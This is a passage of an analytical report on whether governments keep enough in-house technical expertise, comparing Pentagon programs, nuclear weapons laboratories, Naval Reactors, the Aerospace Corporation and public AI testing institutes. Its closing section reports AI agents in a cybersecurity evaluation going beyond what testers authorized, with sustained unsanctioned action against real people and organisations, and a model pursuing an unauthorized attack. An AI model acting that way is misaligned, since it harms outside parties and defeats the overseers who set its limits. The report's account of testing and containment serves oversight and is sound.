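The Pentagon was still impatient after FCS ended, and its leaders again went ahead despite clear findings from government experts. In December 2009 the department approved limited production of that equipment, although its own tests had shown that the equipment was unreliable. A small drone ran for about 5 hours between failures, far short of the required 23. The department's director of operational testing reported that none of the new systems had performed well enough for combat. The acquisition chief acknowledged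 the risks but wanted to get equipment to soldiers quickly. GAO objected that none of the equipment had been designated as urgent.

The Navy's technical managers were still worried about their own staff in 2014. In Government Executive's *Shifting More Work to Defense Labs Could Save Money, Improve Performance*, Rear Admiral Michael Moran and Scott O'Neil, who ran a naval weapons center, wrote that companies were doing nearly 89 percent of the acquisition work at the Naval Air Systems Command. They argued that government engineers who only supervised suppliers and contracts would become "a hollow technical team." They wanted the Navy to act as its own integrator more often, but conceded that its workforce was not ready to do so broadly. They also thought it critical for the government to take ownership of technical standards and the most important interfaces, where the parts of a system connect.

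Their argument is close to von Braun's, and like him they were defending their own institution. Their figures cover only naval aviation, not the staff who design the Navy's ships. The 89 percent does not measure the quality of the work.

By 2018 the heads of acquisition for the three services all stressed the importance of skilled people, in testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing Military Service Acquisition Reform* (2019). James Geurts, who held the job for the Navy, called an experienced and empowered workforce by far the most important influence on results. His Army counterpart, Bruce Jette, complained that the usual 20-year career limited how much training and experience officers could gain. William Roper of the Air Force said software purchases were still running over budget. This was 15 years after the Army had hired Boeing, partly because the Army did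 not know enough about software.

The department's later instructions go against Moran and O'Neil's advice. The deputy secretary's April 2025 memo on privatization probably covers much of the engineering they wanted to bring back in-house.

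## Why has the Department of Energy struggled with laboratories run on similar contracts?

The Army hired an integrator for a single program, but the Department of Energy has always relied on contractors to run its entire nuclear weapons complex. The government owns the weapons laboratories and contractors employ the staff, as at Bettis and Knolls. The weapons programs and Naval Reactors both belong to NNSA. Yet auditors and advisory panels have criticized the department's oversight of its weapons contractors for decades, while Naval Reactors has a far better reputation. The type of contract alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

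### A wartime arrangement

The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime program to build an atomic bomb, needed scientists who mostly did not work for the government. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, at first planned to commission the scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as Army officers. Several leading physicists objected, and in 1943 the University of California agreed to operate the laboratory instead. The government supplied the land, materials and security and reimbursed the university's costs, while the scientists designed the bomb. Companies such as Du Pont built and ran factories on similar terms.

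These agreements developed into the management and operating contract, under which a company, university or other organization runs a government-owned site devoted mainly to an agency's programs. The operator hires nearly everyone at the site and manages their daily work. An ordinary contract describes a product or service in some detail, but nobody in the Army could have written a specification for a plutonium bomb in 1943. Because a management and operating contract covers a broad field of work for years at a time, it cannot settle most technical questions in advance, and the people at the site decide them.

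The Atomic Energy Commission kept the arrangement when it took over the sites in 1947, and the Department of Energy inherited it 30 years later. The University of California ran Los Alamos for 63 years without having to compete for the contract. Contractors built up experience that few federal officials could match. The directors of the three weapons laboratories, all contractor employees, still assess each year whether the country's nuclear weapons remain safe and reliable. The secretary of energy relies on their judgment when reporting to the president.

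This type of contract allows such dependence but does not require it. The Atomic Energy Commission also used contractors to run Bettis and Knolls, and the Department of Energy's 2018 contract with Fluor also covers "management and operation" of the naval laboratories. But Rickover's engineers had studied reactors before they hired Westinghouse, and they kept the power to approve its designs. In the weapons program, the contractors had the expertise from the beginning.

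### On the High Risk List since 1990

Kettl treats nuclear weapons production as one of the extreme cases of government buying without competition. Secrecy also kept outsiders from examining the work. In his account, the department depended on its contractors for much of what it knew about their performance, so it could not reliably tell what it had bought, which is the last of his three questions.

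Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for weapons, was an extreme example. In June 1989 federal agents raided it for evidence of environmental crimes, and its operator, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to several. The department had been paying Rockwell award fees, which depend on how officials rate a contractor's performance.

The next year GAO put the department's contract management on its High Risk List of troubled federal activities, citing a record of "inadequate management and oversight" of contractors. It was still on the list in August 2026, according to GAO (2026), but the listing had become narrower. GAO dropped the Office of Science, which sponsors basic research, in 2009 because it had improved, according to *DOE's Contract Management*. Since 2013 the listing has covered contracts at NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old nuclear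 sites, along with their projects costing $750 million or more.

The Office of Science also uses management and operating contracts, so its removal is further evidence that the department can supervise this kind of contract. Its task is easier in some ways, though, because little of its research involves plutonium and much of it is open, so outside scientists can judge the results.

The cleanup office is a reason not to judge oversight by budget shares. It spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion a year on contracting, which may leave a larger share for its own staff than Naval Reactors has, but it is still on the list.

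NNSA's recent record is mixed. In testimony to a House subcommittee, its administrator, Brandon Williams, acknowledged "embarrassing schedule delays and cost overruns" on many large projects and said he had ordered the redesign of a lithium plant whose cost and schedule had grown unacceptably (Williams 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). But NNSA had completed the first unit of a new bomb, the B61-13, almost a year early.

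### The Augustine–Mies panel

In July 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached a building that stores highly enriched uranium. Federal officials at the site had known about a backlog of security repairs, but believed they could not intervene under a new policy of relying on contractors' own checks. Congress responded by creating a 12-member panel to study how the government managed its nuclear weapons complex. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015) records that Congress already considered the system "broken."

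The panel's chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded nuclear submarines. Congress had created NNSA in 1999 as a partly independent agency within the department, after a series of security and management failures. In *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Augustine and Mies (2014) testified that this "experiment" had failed. They said that lines of authority were confused, too many people could stop important work, and officials and contractors had become adversaries. The Defense Department no longer trusted NNSA to deliver weapons and buildings on time and within budget. They traced most of these problems to a loss of national interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War.

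In the same statement they called the performance of Naval Reactors "world class." At a 2016 hearing, published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017), Augustine drew the contrast again and described most of the rest of NNSA as highly inefficient. Neither chairman's prepared statement explained why Naval Reactors did better. The panel was also not entirely disinterested, since one member, Kirkland Donald, had directed Naval Reactors for eight years, and a subsidiary of Augustine's old company had run Knolls.

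Some of the panel's recommendations nevertheless resemble Naval Reactors' methods. In *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Mies (2016) proposed that the head of the weapons program serve at least six years, that staff rotate between posts and continue their technical education, and that fixed fees replace award fees. He said award fees had diverted "substantial energy and resources" from the laboratories' real work, and he wanted to reward good contractors with longer contracts instead.

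Augustine thought federal officials also faced too few consequences for failure. After the break-in at Y-12, which he investigated for the secretary of energy, the government dismissed the responsible company and its senior managers lost their jobs. He never found out what happened to the federal officials involved, who "sort of just moved from one job to another." Naval Reactors tries to avoid this by making one named engineer responsible for each decision.

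About 50 studies had come before the panel's, many with similar findings. Change was slow after its report too. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that reducing the burden of oversight depended on first settling who was responsible for what. The department did not issue new rules on this until 2016, and a working group was still resolving the details. NNSA later began reforms of its own, but when GAO examined the plans for six of them, most fell short on setting goals, using evidence and monitoring results.

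### Checking the paperwork or checking the work

The laboratories have long complained of too much oversight, much of it from officials who check procedures but cannot judge the science. A congressional commission that visited all 17 of the department's national laboratories accepted much of the complaint. Its co-chairman, Jared Cohon, told the 2016 hearing that laboratories should need fewer approvals to manage their budgets, set pay, build ordinary office buildings and send staff to conferences. The department would set goals for its programs and let the laboratories decide how to meet them.

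Procedural oversight, which the Augustine–Mies panel called "transactional," checks whether a contractor has followed the required steps. Technical oversight checks whether the work is sound. Suppose a laboratory wants to use a new adhesive in a warhead. A procedural reviewer checks that the right people have signed the form and that the laboratory has finished the required tests. A technical reviewer asks whether those tests can predict how the adhesive will behave after 30 years beside radioactive material. The Bell group noticed in 1962 that agencies without technical criteria tend to rely on procedural oversight instead.

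In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos ruptured in the department's underground repository in New Mexico, at a cost of about $500 million. The laboratory's written procedure specified an organic absorbent, and workers had packed the drum with a wheat-based cat litter that reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. An inspector comparing the work with the procedure would not have caught this error, but a chemist who read the procedure might have prevented the accident.

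The accident supports the laboratories' complaint about procedural checks, but it is a poor argument for leaving them unsupervised. Los Alamos had plenty of chemists, and it wrote the faulty procedure itself. The break-in at Y-12 also followed a decision to rely more on a contractor's own checks. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) feared that some of the commission's proposals would weaken oversight of NNSA. POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* describes a cycle in which distrust may lead contractors to hide problems, and the department then adds controls the laboratories find burdensome.

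Naval Reactors helps decide how its laboratories do their work. It may well supervise Bettis and Knolls more closely than the weapons laboratories are supervised, but much of that supervision comes from people who can discuss the engineering. Officials who cannot discuss it can check little except the paperwork.

An agency with too few good reviewers will approve some work late or without a proper look, and hiring more will help. But if its reviewers cannot judge the work, hiring more people like them produces more audits and no better decisions. The agency then needs different people, and perhaps fewer of them. Augustine and Mies seem to have thought NNSA had reviewers who could not judge the work, because their panel recommended fewer audits and a fresh review of how many federal employees it needed. Mies also described "many pockets" of technically competent people working in a poor management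 culture, so a lack of knowledge was only part of the trouble.

An agency can also neglect both kinds of oversight. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) found that NNSA had bought a safety reporting system without setting criteria for judging whether the finished software met its users' needs. It also found that officials had not completed the required evaluation of the contractor for the first year.

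### How large is the federal staff?

NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $577 million for a federal staff of 1,992, who would oversee about $30 billion of programs outside Naval Reactors. The staff request is about 2 percent of the amount overseen, compared with 3 percent at Naval Reactors.

The two figures are only roughly comparable. The Naval Reactors share leaves out the many staff whom the Navy pays, and NNSA's leaves out the federal agents and pilots who transport nuclear weapons, because their pay comes from a separate account. Both budgets include large construction projects, so a year of heavy building can lower the share even if the staff does not change. Both staffing accounts also cover office expenses and administrative employees as well as engineers.

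The gap looks wider by head count. NNSA's contractors employ about 60,000 people outside the naval program, or 30 per federal employee, while Naval Reactors had about nine laboratory employees per federal employee in 2003. But the 60,000 include factory workers, and the Naval Reactors figure covers only its two main laboratories.

The field offices are a closer comparison. NNSA has requested $20.4 million for its office at Los Alamos, where the laboratory would receive $6.4 billion. It has requested almost exactly the same amount for the office that oversees Bettis, Knolls and the naval program's Idaho site, which would together receive $2.2 billion. Relative to the money going to the sites it oversees, the naval office's budget is nearly three times as large, even before counting anyone the Navy pays. Headquarters staff also supervise the laboratories in both programs, so the field offices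 do only part of the supervision.

The 2027 budget request would raise weapons spending by 35 percent over the regular 2026 appropriation, but federal salaries and expenses by only 10 percent. By July 2026 the armed services committees of both houses had backed the full $577 million requested for salaries and expenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). But the House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that would give NNSA as a whole 17 percent less than it requested.

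The department as a whole lost more than 3,500 employees in 2025. Williams told Congress that NNSA was struggling to recruit and keep specialists, and that 16.6 percent of its federal staff would be eligible to retire by the end of September 2026. NNSA plans to cut some jobs so it can add a limited number of staff for weapons modernization. If the laboratories are right about procedural checks, the number of staff who could have spotted the wrong absorbent matters more than whether the agency reaches 1,992 employees.

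## Does Naval Reactors' record prove that in-house expertise is what matters?

NASA, the Army and the nuclear weapons program all ran into trouble while depending on contractors' knowledge. Naval Reactors kept its own engineers, and by 2003 the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. This one example shows that a government can keep this kind of knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge caused the success, because Naval Reactors also has unusual legal powers, suppliers, recruits and technology.

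Ronald O'Rourke, a naval analyst at the Congressional Research Service, listed reasons for the office's success in June 2014, in testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Case Studies in DOD Acquisition* (2015). He attributed it "in part" to how the office is set up:

- a clear and focused mission
- total responsibility and accountability for that mission
- a director with a high rank and a long term
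- central control of the program's suppliers
- a fairly flat structure, with staff who fully understand the technology they buy

O'Rourke also credited the office's working methods, including its technical standards, quality control, detailed procedures, careful selection of staff and continuous training. In-house knowledge is only half of one item in his first list, although much of this second list describes how the office builds and uses that knowledge. He did not rank the items or estimate how much each contributed.

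O'Rourke's examples could not have settled the question anyway. The committee let witnesses choose their own cases, and he chose seven Navy successes. In a later talk published by the Naval Submarine League, he said he had worried a little that submarines were over-represented. The larger problem is that his list, like Huitink's four weapons programs, includes no failures for comparison.

O'Rourke's other cases do not all depend on in-house expertise. He credited the Virginia-class submarine program with finishing more of the design before construction, setting modest requirements and using technology from earlier submarines. The Navy got a floating transfer base for less than half the expected cost by adapting a commercial oil tanker design. He did advise the government to keep a workforce "that understands what it is buying," but this was one of seven lessons, which also included realistic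 prices and suitable contracts.

In 2014 the shipyards were delivering Virginia-class submarines ahead of schedule. More recently, a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing described the Navy's nuclear shipbuilding as "riddled with delays." Naval Reactors is responsible for the submarines' reactors but not for the rest of the ship, so its expertise has not prevented late deliveries.

### Was it Rickover's authority?

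The most developed alternative explanation comes from Clare (2026), a retired Navy captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute. In *Delegate to Innovate*, Clare argues that military innovation succeeds when one named leader has all the necessary authority and stays long enough to answer for the result. Rickover, a leading example, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission by 1949, so he could propose something from one agency and then persuade the other to approve it. That year he drafted the Navy's formal requirement for a nuclear submarine, which was not an engineering officer's job, and got an admiral with the proper authority to sign it.

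Rickover nearly lost this position. The Navy passed him over for promotion in 1951 and again in 1952, which would have forced him to retire by the end of June 1953, before *Nautilus* was finished. Congress held up the Navy's promotion list while it investigated. A new board was then told to select an engineering captain with experience in nuclear propulsion, and Rickover was the only one who qualified. If Congress had not stepped in, many of the same engineers would probably have carried on under someone else, and we cannot know how well they would have done.

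Clare also describes a failure, which makes the argument stronger than a list of successes would. In the 1960s the United States and West Germany tried to jointly develop a tank, the MBT-70. The US secretary of defense personally supported the project, but the two countries divided authority over it, and Congress ended it in 1970. The Army then put one general clearly in charge of building its next tank, the M1, which is still in service. The comparison is imperfect because the M1's designers also did not have to reconcile two countries' engineering standards and ideas about tank warfare.

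Of Clare's cases, the F-117A stealth fighter is the hardest to reconcile with von Braun's view. William Perry, then an under secretary of defense, managed the project with a team of five officers. They dealt with opposition in the Air Force and found the money, while Lockheed built the aircraft. Five officers cannot have duplicated much of Lockheed's engineering knowledge. When a project has a capable contractor and a powerful sponsor, the government may sometimes get a good result without a large technical staff.

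The evidence from Rickover's own years is not enough to separate the effects of authority from those of expertise. Clare thinks Rickover's detailed knowledge helped him persuade the Navy, Congress and President Truman that a nuclear submarine was feasible. Members of Congress defended him because they doubted anyone else could do the job. So his expertise helped him gain authority, which he then used to build a staff of experts.

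Since 1982, the office has kept its safety record under directors who lacked Rickover's personal following in Congress, so his standing there cannot be the whole explanation. But those directors inherited most of his formal powers, which President Reagan's executive order had preserved, so we can learn little from their success about how the same engineers would do under a director with less formal power.

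### Technology, suppliers and money

Nuclear propulsion changes more slowly than software. The Navy settled on pressurized water in the 1950s, so what an engineer learns about these reactors can stay useful for a whole career. This must make expertise easier to keep. But slow change does not explain how the program began, when there was no nuclear power industry and Rickover had two kinds of reactor developed in parallel because either might fail.

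Clare counts at least 13 major reactor accidents in the Soviet and Russian fleets, many of them deadly, and none in the US Navy. So naval reactors are not easy to run safely just because someone has already invented them. The comparison also weakens a simple version of the case for in-house expertise. Soviet reactor designers worked for the state too, so putting experts on the government's payroll was clearly not enough. How much freedom they had to object, and whether anyone listened, may have mattered more.

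In the 1980s, most of the capacity of Naval Reactors' component manufacturers was dedicated to the nuclear Navy, which gave the office strong leverage over them. But the Navy's shipyards also relied heavily on its business, and they show that a supplier can perform badly even when it depends on its customer. Only two private yards were qualified to build nuclear ships, so the Navy could not easily take its business elsewhere.

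During the 1970s, the three largest Navy shipbuilders claimed an extra $2.7 billion from the Navy, which settled for $1.5 billion, according to GAO's *Assessment of Admiral Rickover's Recommendations To Improve Defense Procurement* (1983). One company's workforce grew from 12,000 in 1971 to 26,000 in 1977, while the share of skilled workers fell from 85 to 50 percent. Rickover blamed the claims on such hasty hiring. Officials at Electric Boat, one of the two nuclear yards, also blamed the government for authorizing ships too early and using fixed-price contracts before the designs were ready.

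A captive supply base therefore cannot explain good results by itself. Central control of suppliers, which is on O'Rourke's list, is harder to rule out. Naval Reactors has always had both control over its component makers and the knowledge to use it, so no period in its history shows the effect of one without the other.

Funding may also explain Naval Reactors' success, though more money does not reliably produce better results. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2025) reports that the Navy's shipbuilding budget nearly doubled over two decades while the Navy repeatedly failed to expand the fleet as planned. Steady funding may matter more. Rickover told Congress years in advance what he would need and sent the same people back each year with the same account, which helped him avoid the funding swings that other defense programs suffered. He could do this because his staff stayed and knew the subject,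 so the effects of stable funding and expertise are also hard to separate.

Even Naval Reactors has had limited funding. The Department of Energy acknowledges that over the past decade the office had to reduce its longer-term technology work to pay for new infrastructure. Any harm to future reactor designs may not be visible for many years.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for Naval Reactors' success, since the weapons laboratories were also secretive and had a much worse reputation for management. But it does make that success harder to measure. The Navy would have trouble hiding a major reactor accident for decades, while it could much more easily hide a pump that cost twice what it should have. So outsiders know more about the office's safety than about whether it gets good value for money.

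That leaves military recruitment. The Department of Energy claims that military engineers who complete the office's training have skills far beyond those of nuclear engineers elsewhere in government or industry, but it gives no comparison to support this. Military experience alone cannot explain the office's success, because Rickover and Packard both complained about officers who managed weapons programs without enough technical training.

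Recruiting through the Navy mostly explains how the office gets its experts and keeps them through their first years of training, so it is more a condition for their expertise than a competing explanation for the office's record. A civilian agency would have to find another way to recruit engineers and keep them while they train. We cannot tell how much of the engineers' ability comes from the training and how much from selecting good people.

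### Good engineers, expensive purchases

Naval Reactors' purchasing has been less impressive than its engineering. In the early 1980s General Electric and Westinghouse bought most reactor components for Naval Reactors, whose representatives reviewed and approved every purchase of $25,000 or more. GAO's *Observations on Two Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Procurement Practices* (1985) found that some of these purchases had cost more than necessary.

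GAO examined all ten fiscal 1983 purchases of materials with long lead times. General Electric and Westinghouse had bought the materials through component manufacturers, which added their own profit and overhead, instead of directly from the suppliers. GAO estimated that buying directly would have saved $4 million to $8 million. The two companies replied that direct purchases would take extra work and could lead to claims if materials arrived late or defective. GAO found that neither company had done any analysis to support this. A Naval Reactors official said that about half the material bought in the past had been passed between manufacturers without significant problems.

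The contractors also paid some suppliers more than their competitors charged, to keep them in the program or to meet delivery dates. They made 23 such awards between fiscal 1979 and 1983, paying more than $19 million in total premiums. Paying extra to preserve a second supplier can be sensible when there are so few. GAO did not object to the practice, but it complained that nobody had worked out the smallest order that would keep each supplier going. On four of the awards, GAO thought the contractors could have avoided $6.1 million of the $11.5 million in premiums.

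Two months later, GAO's *Overpricing on Naval Nuclear Contract* (1985) questioned prices that the program's own field offices had negotiated for reactor cores. One contract allowed for inflation in the price of certain materials, but the contractor bought them earlier than expected at the original price. The government also accepted more than $3 million in profit on work that a contractor gave to another part of its own company, without writing the formal justification that GAO thought was necessary.

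These sums were small for a program that spent almost $990 million on reactor components in fiscal 1983. But Naval Reactors had approved the purchases, and checking such prices is part of a smart buyer's job. The audits describe an office with strong engineering and some weak contracting, which is close to the case that would help settle the dispute between von Braun and Kelman. The office got safe reactors and paid somewhat too much for some of their parts. This suggests that engineering and contracting skills each bring their own benefit and that neither can fully replace the other, although two audits from one year are thin evidence.

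When Rickover retired in 1982, he also gave Congress proposals for contracting reform, which GAO assessed the following January. GAO agreed with him on many points, including that hasty hiring at shipyards is dangerous, that financial incentives need great care, and that contractors' claims should have a time limit. It also thought officials should have the power to refuse an unrealistically low bid if the contractor would probably recover its losses from the government later.

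GAO rejected two of Rickover's tougher ideas. He wanted to abolish or drastically cut government support for research that companies start themselves, which he considered a subsidy. GAO thought the government would lose some of the benefit of private innovation. He also wanted the Pentagon to stop paying an entire corporation if any part of it stopped work on a defense contract. The Pentagon considered this legally unsound and impractical, and GAO agreed. Rickover's mastery of reactor engineering did not make him equally reliable on contract law or on how private companies innovate.

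### The Idaho fuel facility

The most expensive recent failure is a building. Naval Reactors is constructing a facility at the Idaho National Laboratory to unload spent fuel from ships and prepare it for storage. The existing facility is more than 60 years old and cannot unload the long containers that now carry fuel from aircraft carriers. GAO's *Naval Reactors* (2024) gives the first four official estimates for the new one, and the Department of Energy gives the latest:

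| Date of estimate | Total cost, billions of dollars | Fiscal year of completion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 1.69 | 2025 |
| October 2019 | 2.06 | 2026 |
| July 2021 | 2.33 | 2026 |
| October 2022 | 3.00 | 2028 |
| May 2025 | 4.53 | 2031 |

The cost has grown to nearly 2.7 times the original estimate, and the completion date has slipped by more than six years. Some causes were outside the office's control, including the pandemic, a shortage of construction workers and unexpected conditions underground. Others were within its control. For example, the company pouring the foundation did not fully understand the quality requirements, and the concrete cracked. Work stopped for about four months in 2022.

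Naval Reactors relied on Fluor, the laboratories' operator, to find out what had gone wrong. Fluor was also responsible for managing the project, and its project managers signed each assessment. Fluor had hired another company, Jacobs, to manage construction and supervise the builders. In April 2020 Fluor reported that its construction subcontractor was slow to correct quality problems. It reported much the same in September 2023, when some corrections were two years late.

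Officials told GAO that they did their own "intrusive oversight" of the contractors and did not need outsiders to do it. GAO disagreed. It found that Naval Reactors had never commissioned an independent analysis of the causes, and that nobody had independently assessed the cost since 2018. NNSA accepted all six of GAO's recommendations in December 2024, but said it had already completed the independent reviews GAO was asking for. GAO replied that project managers, or people who answered to them, had done those reviews.

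On the Idaho project, the government accepted the contractor's diagnosis of problems for which the contractor was partly responsible. That is much less scrutiny than headquarters gives a new valve, and it resembles the arrangement that critics of the weapons program describe.

The project is also the closest thing to a test within Naval Reactors. The office still had its director's long term, its legal powers, its military recruits and its good reputation in Congress, but the project went over budget, so none of these guarantees success. The office's expertise is in reactors, and it presumably had much less experience supervising a large construction site. On this reading, Idaho supports the case for expertise, because the same office did worse when it moved away from what it knew best.

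The test has flaws, however. Builders have other customers, so the office also lacked its usual hold over suppliers, and Fluor had trouble attracting subcontractors. Nuclear construction often goes over budget under other managers too. Besides two projects at Y-12 that accounted for most of the total overrun, GAO found that seven of NNSA's 16 major projects under way had exceeded their original budgets by more than 20 percent or were expected to. GAO also did not examine whether Naval Reactors had enough construction engineers. The project could have gone wrong because the office lacked knowledge, because it was too confident in its own oversight, or because such buildings are hard to build.

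The delay hurts the rest of the program. Unprocessed carrier fuel is piling up in temporary storage, and in 2024 officials expected the backlog to last until the early 2040s. The facility's completion date has slipped again since then. For fiscal 2027 the Department of Energy wants $692 million for the facility, about seven times what it wants for work on future submarine technology, which is meant to keep reactor designers in practice.

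### Would a closed office work elsewhere?

In his Acquisition Talk article, Eric Lofgren admires Naval Reactors' technical culture and is amazed that it is not standard across the Defense Department. But he thinks it is just as well that most acquisition offices are less closed off. Designers of nuclear propulsion can do much of their work separately from the rest of the ship, and Naval Reactors had to coordinate with only three classes of ship then in development or production. Space systems, communications networks and weapons have to work with equipment from many other programs, which would be difficult if the offices in charge of them guarded their independence as closely as Naval Reactors does.

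The Army's Future Combat Systems illustrates Lofgren's point. The Army badly needed network engineers, but if it had put them in a separate office like Naval Reactors, they might have designed an excellent network that did not suit the vehicles and sensors it had to connect. He objects to isolating experts, not to employing them, so an agency could still copy Naval Reactors' recruitment and training without putting its experts in a separate office.

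### Experts outside the civil service

An agency may not need to employ all its experts directly. In 2003, the Aerospace Corporation, the FFRDC that checks Air Force rockets, had about 3,200 employees. Of these, 2,200 were technical staff, 70 percent of whom had a master's or a doctorate. Naval Reactors had 300 engineers at its headquarters that year, though it could also call on its laboratories.

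The corporation's engineers follow a launch from the first requirements until after the flight. They review the design, how the satellite fits the rocket, the software and preparations at the launch site. They also have their own laboratories for tests. Before the launch, the corporation sends the Air Force a formal letter stating that it has independently verified that the rocket is ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the corporation "uniquely independent" because it faced no pressure over schedules or costs.

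The board credited this work with a large reduction in engineering errors. It reported that 2.9 percent of launches with the corporation's verification failed, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector.

The difference is large, but the board did not adjust the figures for other possible explanations. Commercial customers may have used newer or cheaper rockets, and the Air Force may have been willing to pay for more testing and to wait longer when something looked wrong. The board also did not say how many launches the rates covered. Failures are rare, so two or three more or fewer of them could change a rate considerably. A fair comparison would need similar rockets carrying similar satellites in the same years, some with the corporation's review and some without.

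Even so, the Aerospace Corporation is good evidence that a government can get serious, independent technical advice from people who are not civil servants, which weakens the claim that the knowledge has to sit inside the agency. The Air Force pays the corporation to judge rockets that others build. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although a nonprofit adviser still has its own funding to protect, as the Bell group warned. The Air Force also keeps the decision to launch, so it needs at least a few officers who can follow the corporation's reasoning and recognize when to question it.

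## How much do public bodies now know about frontier AI models?

The Air Force can have the Aerospace Corporation review a rocket from its first requirements onward because the Air Force pays for the launch. Governments lack this leverage over frontier AI labs, which develop their models mostly with private money and sell them worldwide. An agency that buys access to a finished model gains no right to see how the lab made it or to approve the next one. Officials therefore know mainly what the labs agree to show them, except in the European Union, where the law gives officials some rights to information.

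An official could know three things about a lab's work. The first is what a finished model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. The second is how the lab trained it, including the data, the amount of computing, the behavior the lab rewarded and the problems its engineers ran into. The third is what the lab is building next and how soon it will be ready. Naval Reactors knows all three about its reactors because it directs the work from the design stage onward.

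### Two testing offices without legal powers

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, and the institute has tested frontier models since that November, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff measure model abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, try to defeat companies' safeguards, and study why models sometimes act against their users' intentions. They cannot force a company to hand over a model, so their access depends on voluntary arrangements. The AISI blog describes several, including collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a 2026 partnership with Microsoft.

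CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, but it is still better known as CAISI.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing, according to its mission statement. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation." The same office therefore has to look for dangers in American models and defend their makers from foreign regulators.

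CAISI also leads a task force on AI and national security that included more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. The Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency belong to it. Some of the member agencies may have learned things about frontier models that they keep secret, so the public record may understate what the US government knows.

In 2026 leading American companies agreed to submit models to CAISI before release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the administration did not disclose the details. In May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that summer. Without those details, outsiders cannot easily judge how long CAISI has with each model, or whether its staff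 can test the model with its safeguards switched off.

A voluntary agreement can still produce a serious test, and the labs have reasons to cooperate. An independent tester may catch a problem before customers do, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But unlike Naval Reactors, CAISI and UK AISI cannot require a company to supply a missing analysis. A company can also give testers less time or access for its next model, so they have a reason to avoid offending it.

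### Staff, money and computing

UK AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that this is almost six times CAISI's funding, and that UK AISI has more than three times as many employees. Transformer put CAISI's budget for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gave a wider funding gap of about eight to one, but listed only the $10 million annual allocation.

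The Department of Energy is asking for $71.8 million to cover its share of Naval Reactors' federal staff. UK AISI's budget, a little under $90 million, is somewhat larger, and CAISI's is about a fifth as large. This comparison overstates UK AISI's relative resources, because Naval Reactors can also direct two laboratories with nearly 8,000 employees. UK AISI and CAISI have no such laboratories, and they are trying to follow several competing companies whose products change within months.

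Both offices seem to have good people. Transformer wrote that many people consider CAISI's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting models to do what their developers intend. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They bring knowledge of how labs train models, much as Rickover's group brought what it had learned at Oak Ridge. But Rickover's engineers then worked on reactors for decades, while a researcher who leaves a lab for the government no longer sees the lab's newest methods.

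Both offices compete with the labs for staff. In 2025 UK AISI was advertising senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and most US civil servants' pay was capped at about $195,000. Frontier labs often pay experienced researchers several times as much, counting shares. The Bell group found a similar problem in 1962, although the gap was much smaller. A public office can partly make up for low pay with interesting work and a chance to influence policy, but CAISI has had trouble offering that influence.

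UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1 billion worth of public computing. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, and some tests are cheap. In the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack, the median successful run by OpenAI's latest model cost $168. But UK AISI has found that AI agents score higher when evaluators let them use more computing, so an office that cannot afford long runs may underestimate a model. CAISI pays for its tests from the same small budget as its salaries.

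### What have the British tests added?

The labs test their own models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards or model cards. To be worth its cost, a public tester should find things the labs missed or confirm claims that outsiders have no other reason to trust, and UK AISI has done some of both.

Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. This is useful evidence that UK AISI can find vulnerabilities in frontier models, because the companies themselves credited it. It is weaker evidence that CAISI found none, because CAISI might have reported its findings privately to the companies or other agencies.

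In August 2026 UK AISI told OpenAI that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had gone beyond what the testers had authorized, in what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." OpenAI said that two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest involved models from another lab. UK AISI later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized attack. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra took similar actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

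Both the companies and UK AISI learned from these events. UK AISI's own test had let the agents reach people outside the test, and in October the institute described security improvements and acknowledged that it had more work to do. A government that wants to test models for dangerous abilities needs engineers who can contain the models as well as evaluate them.

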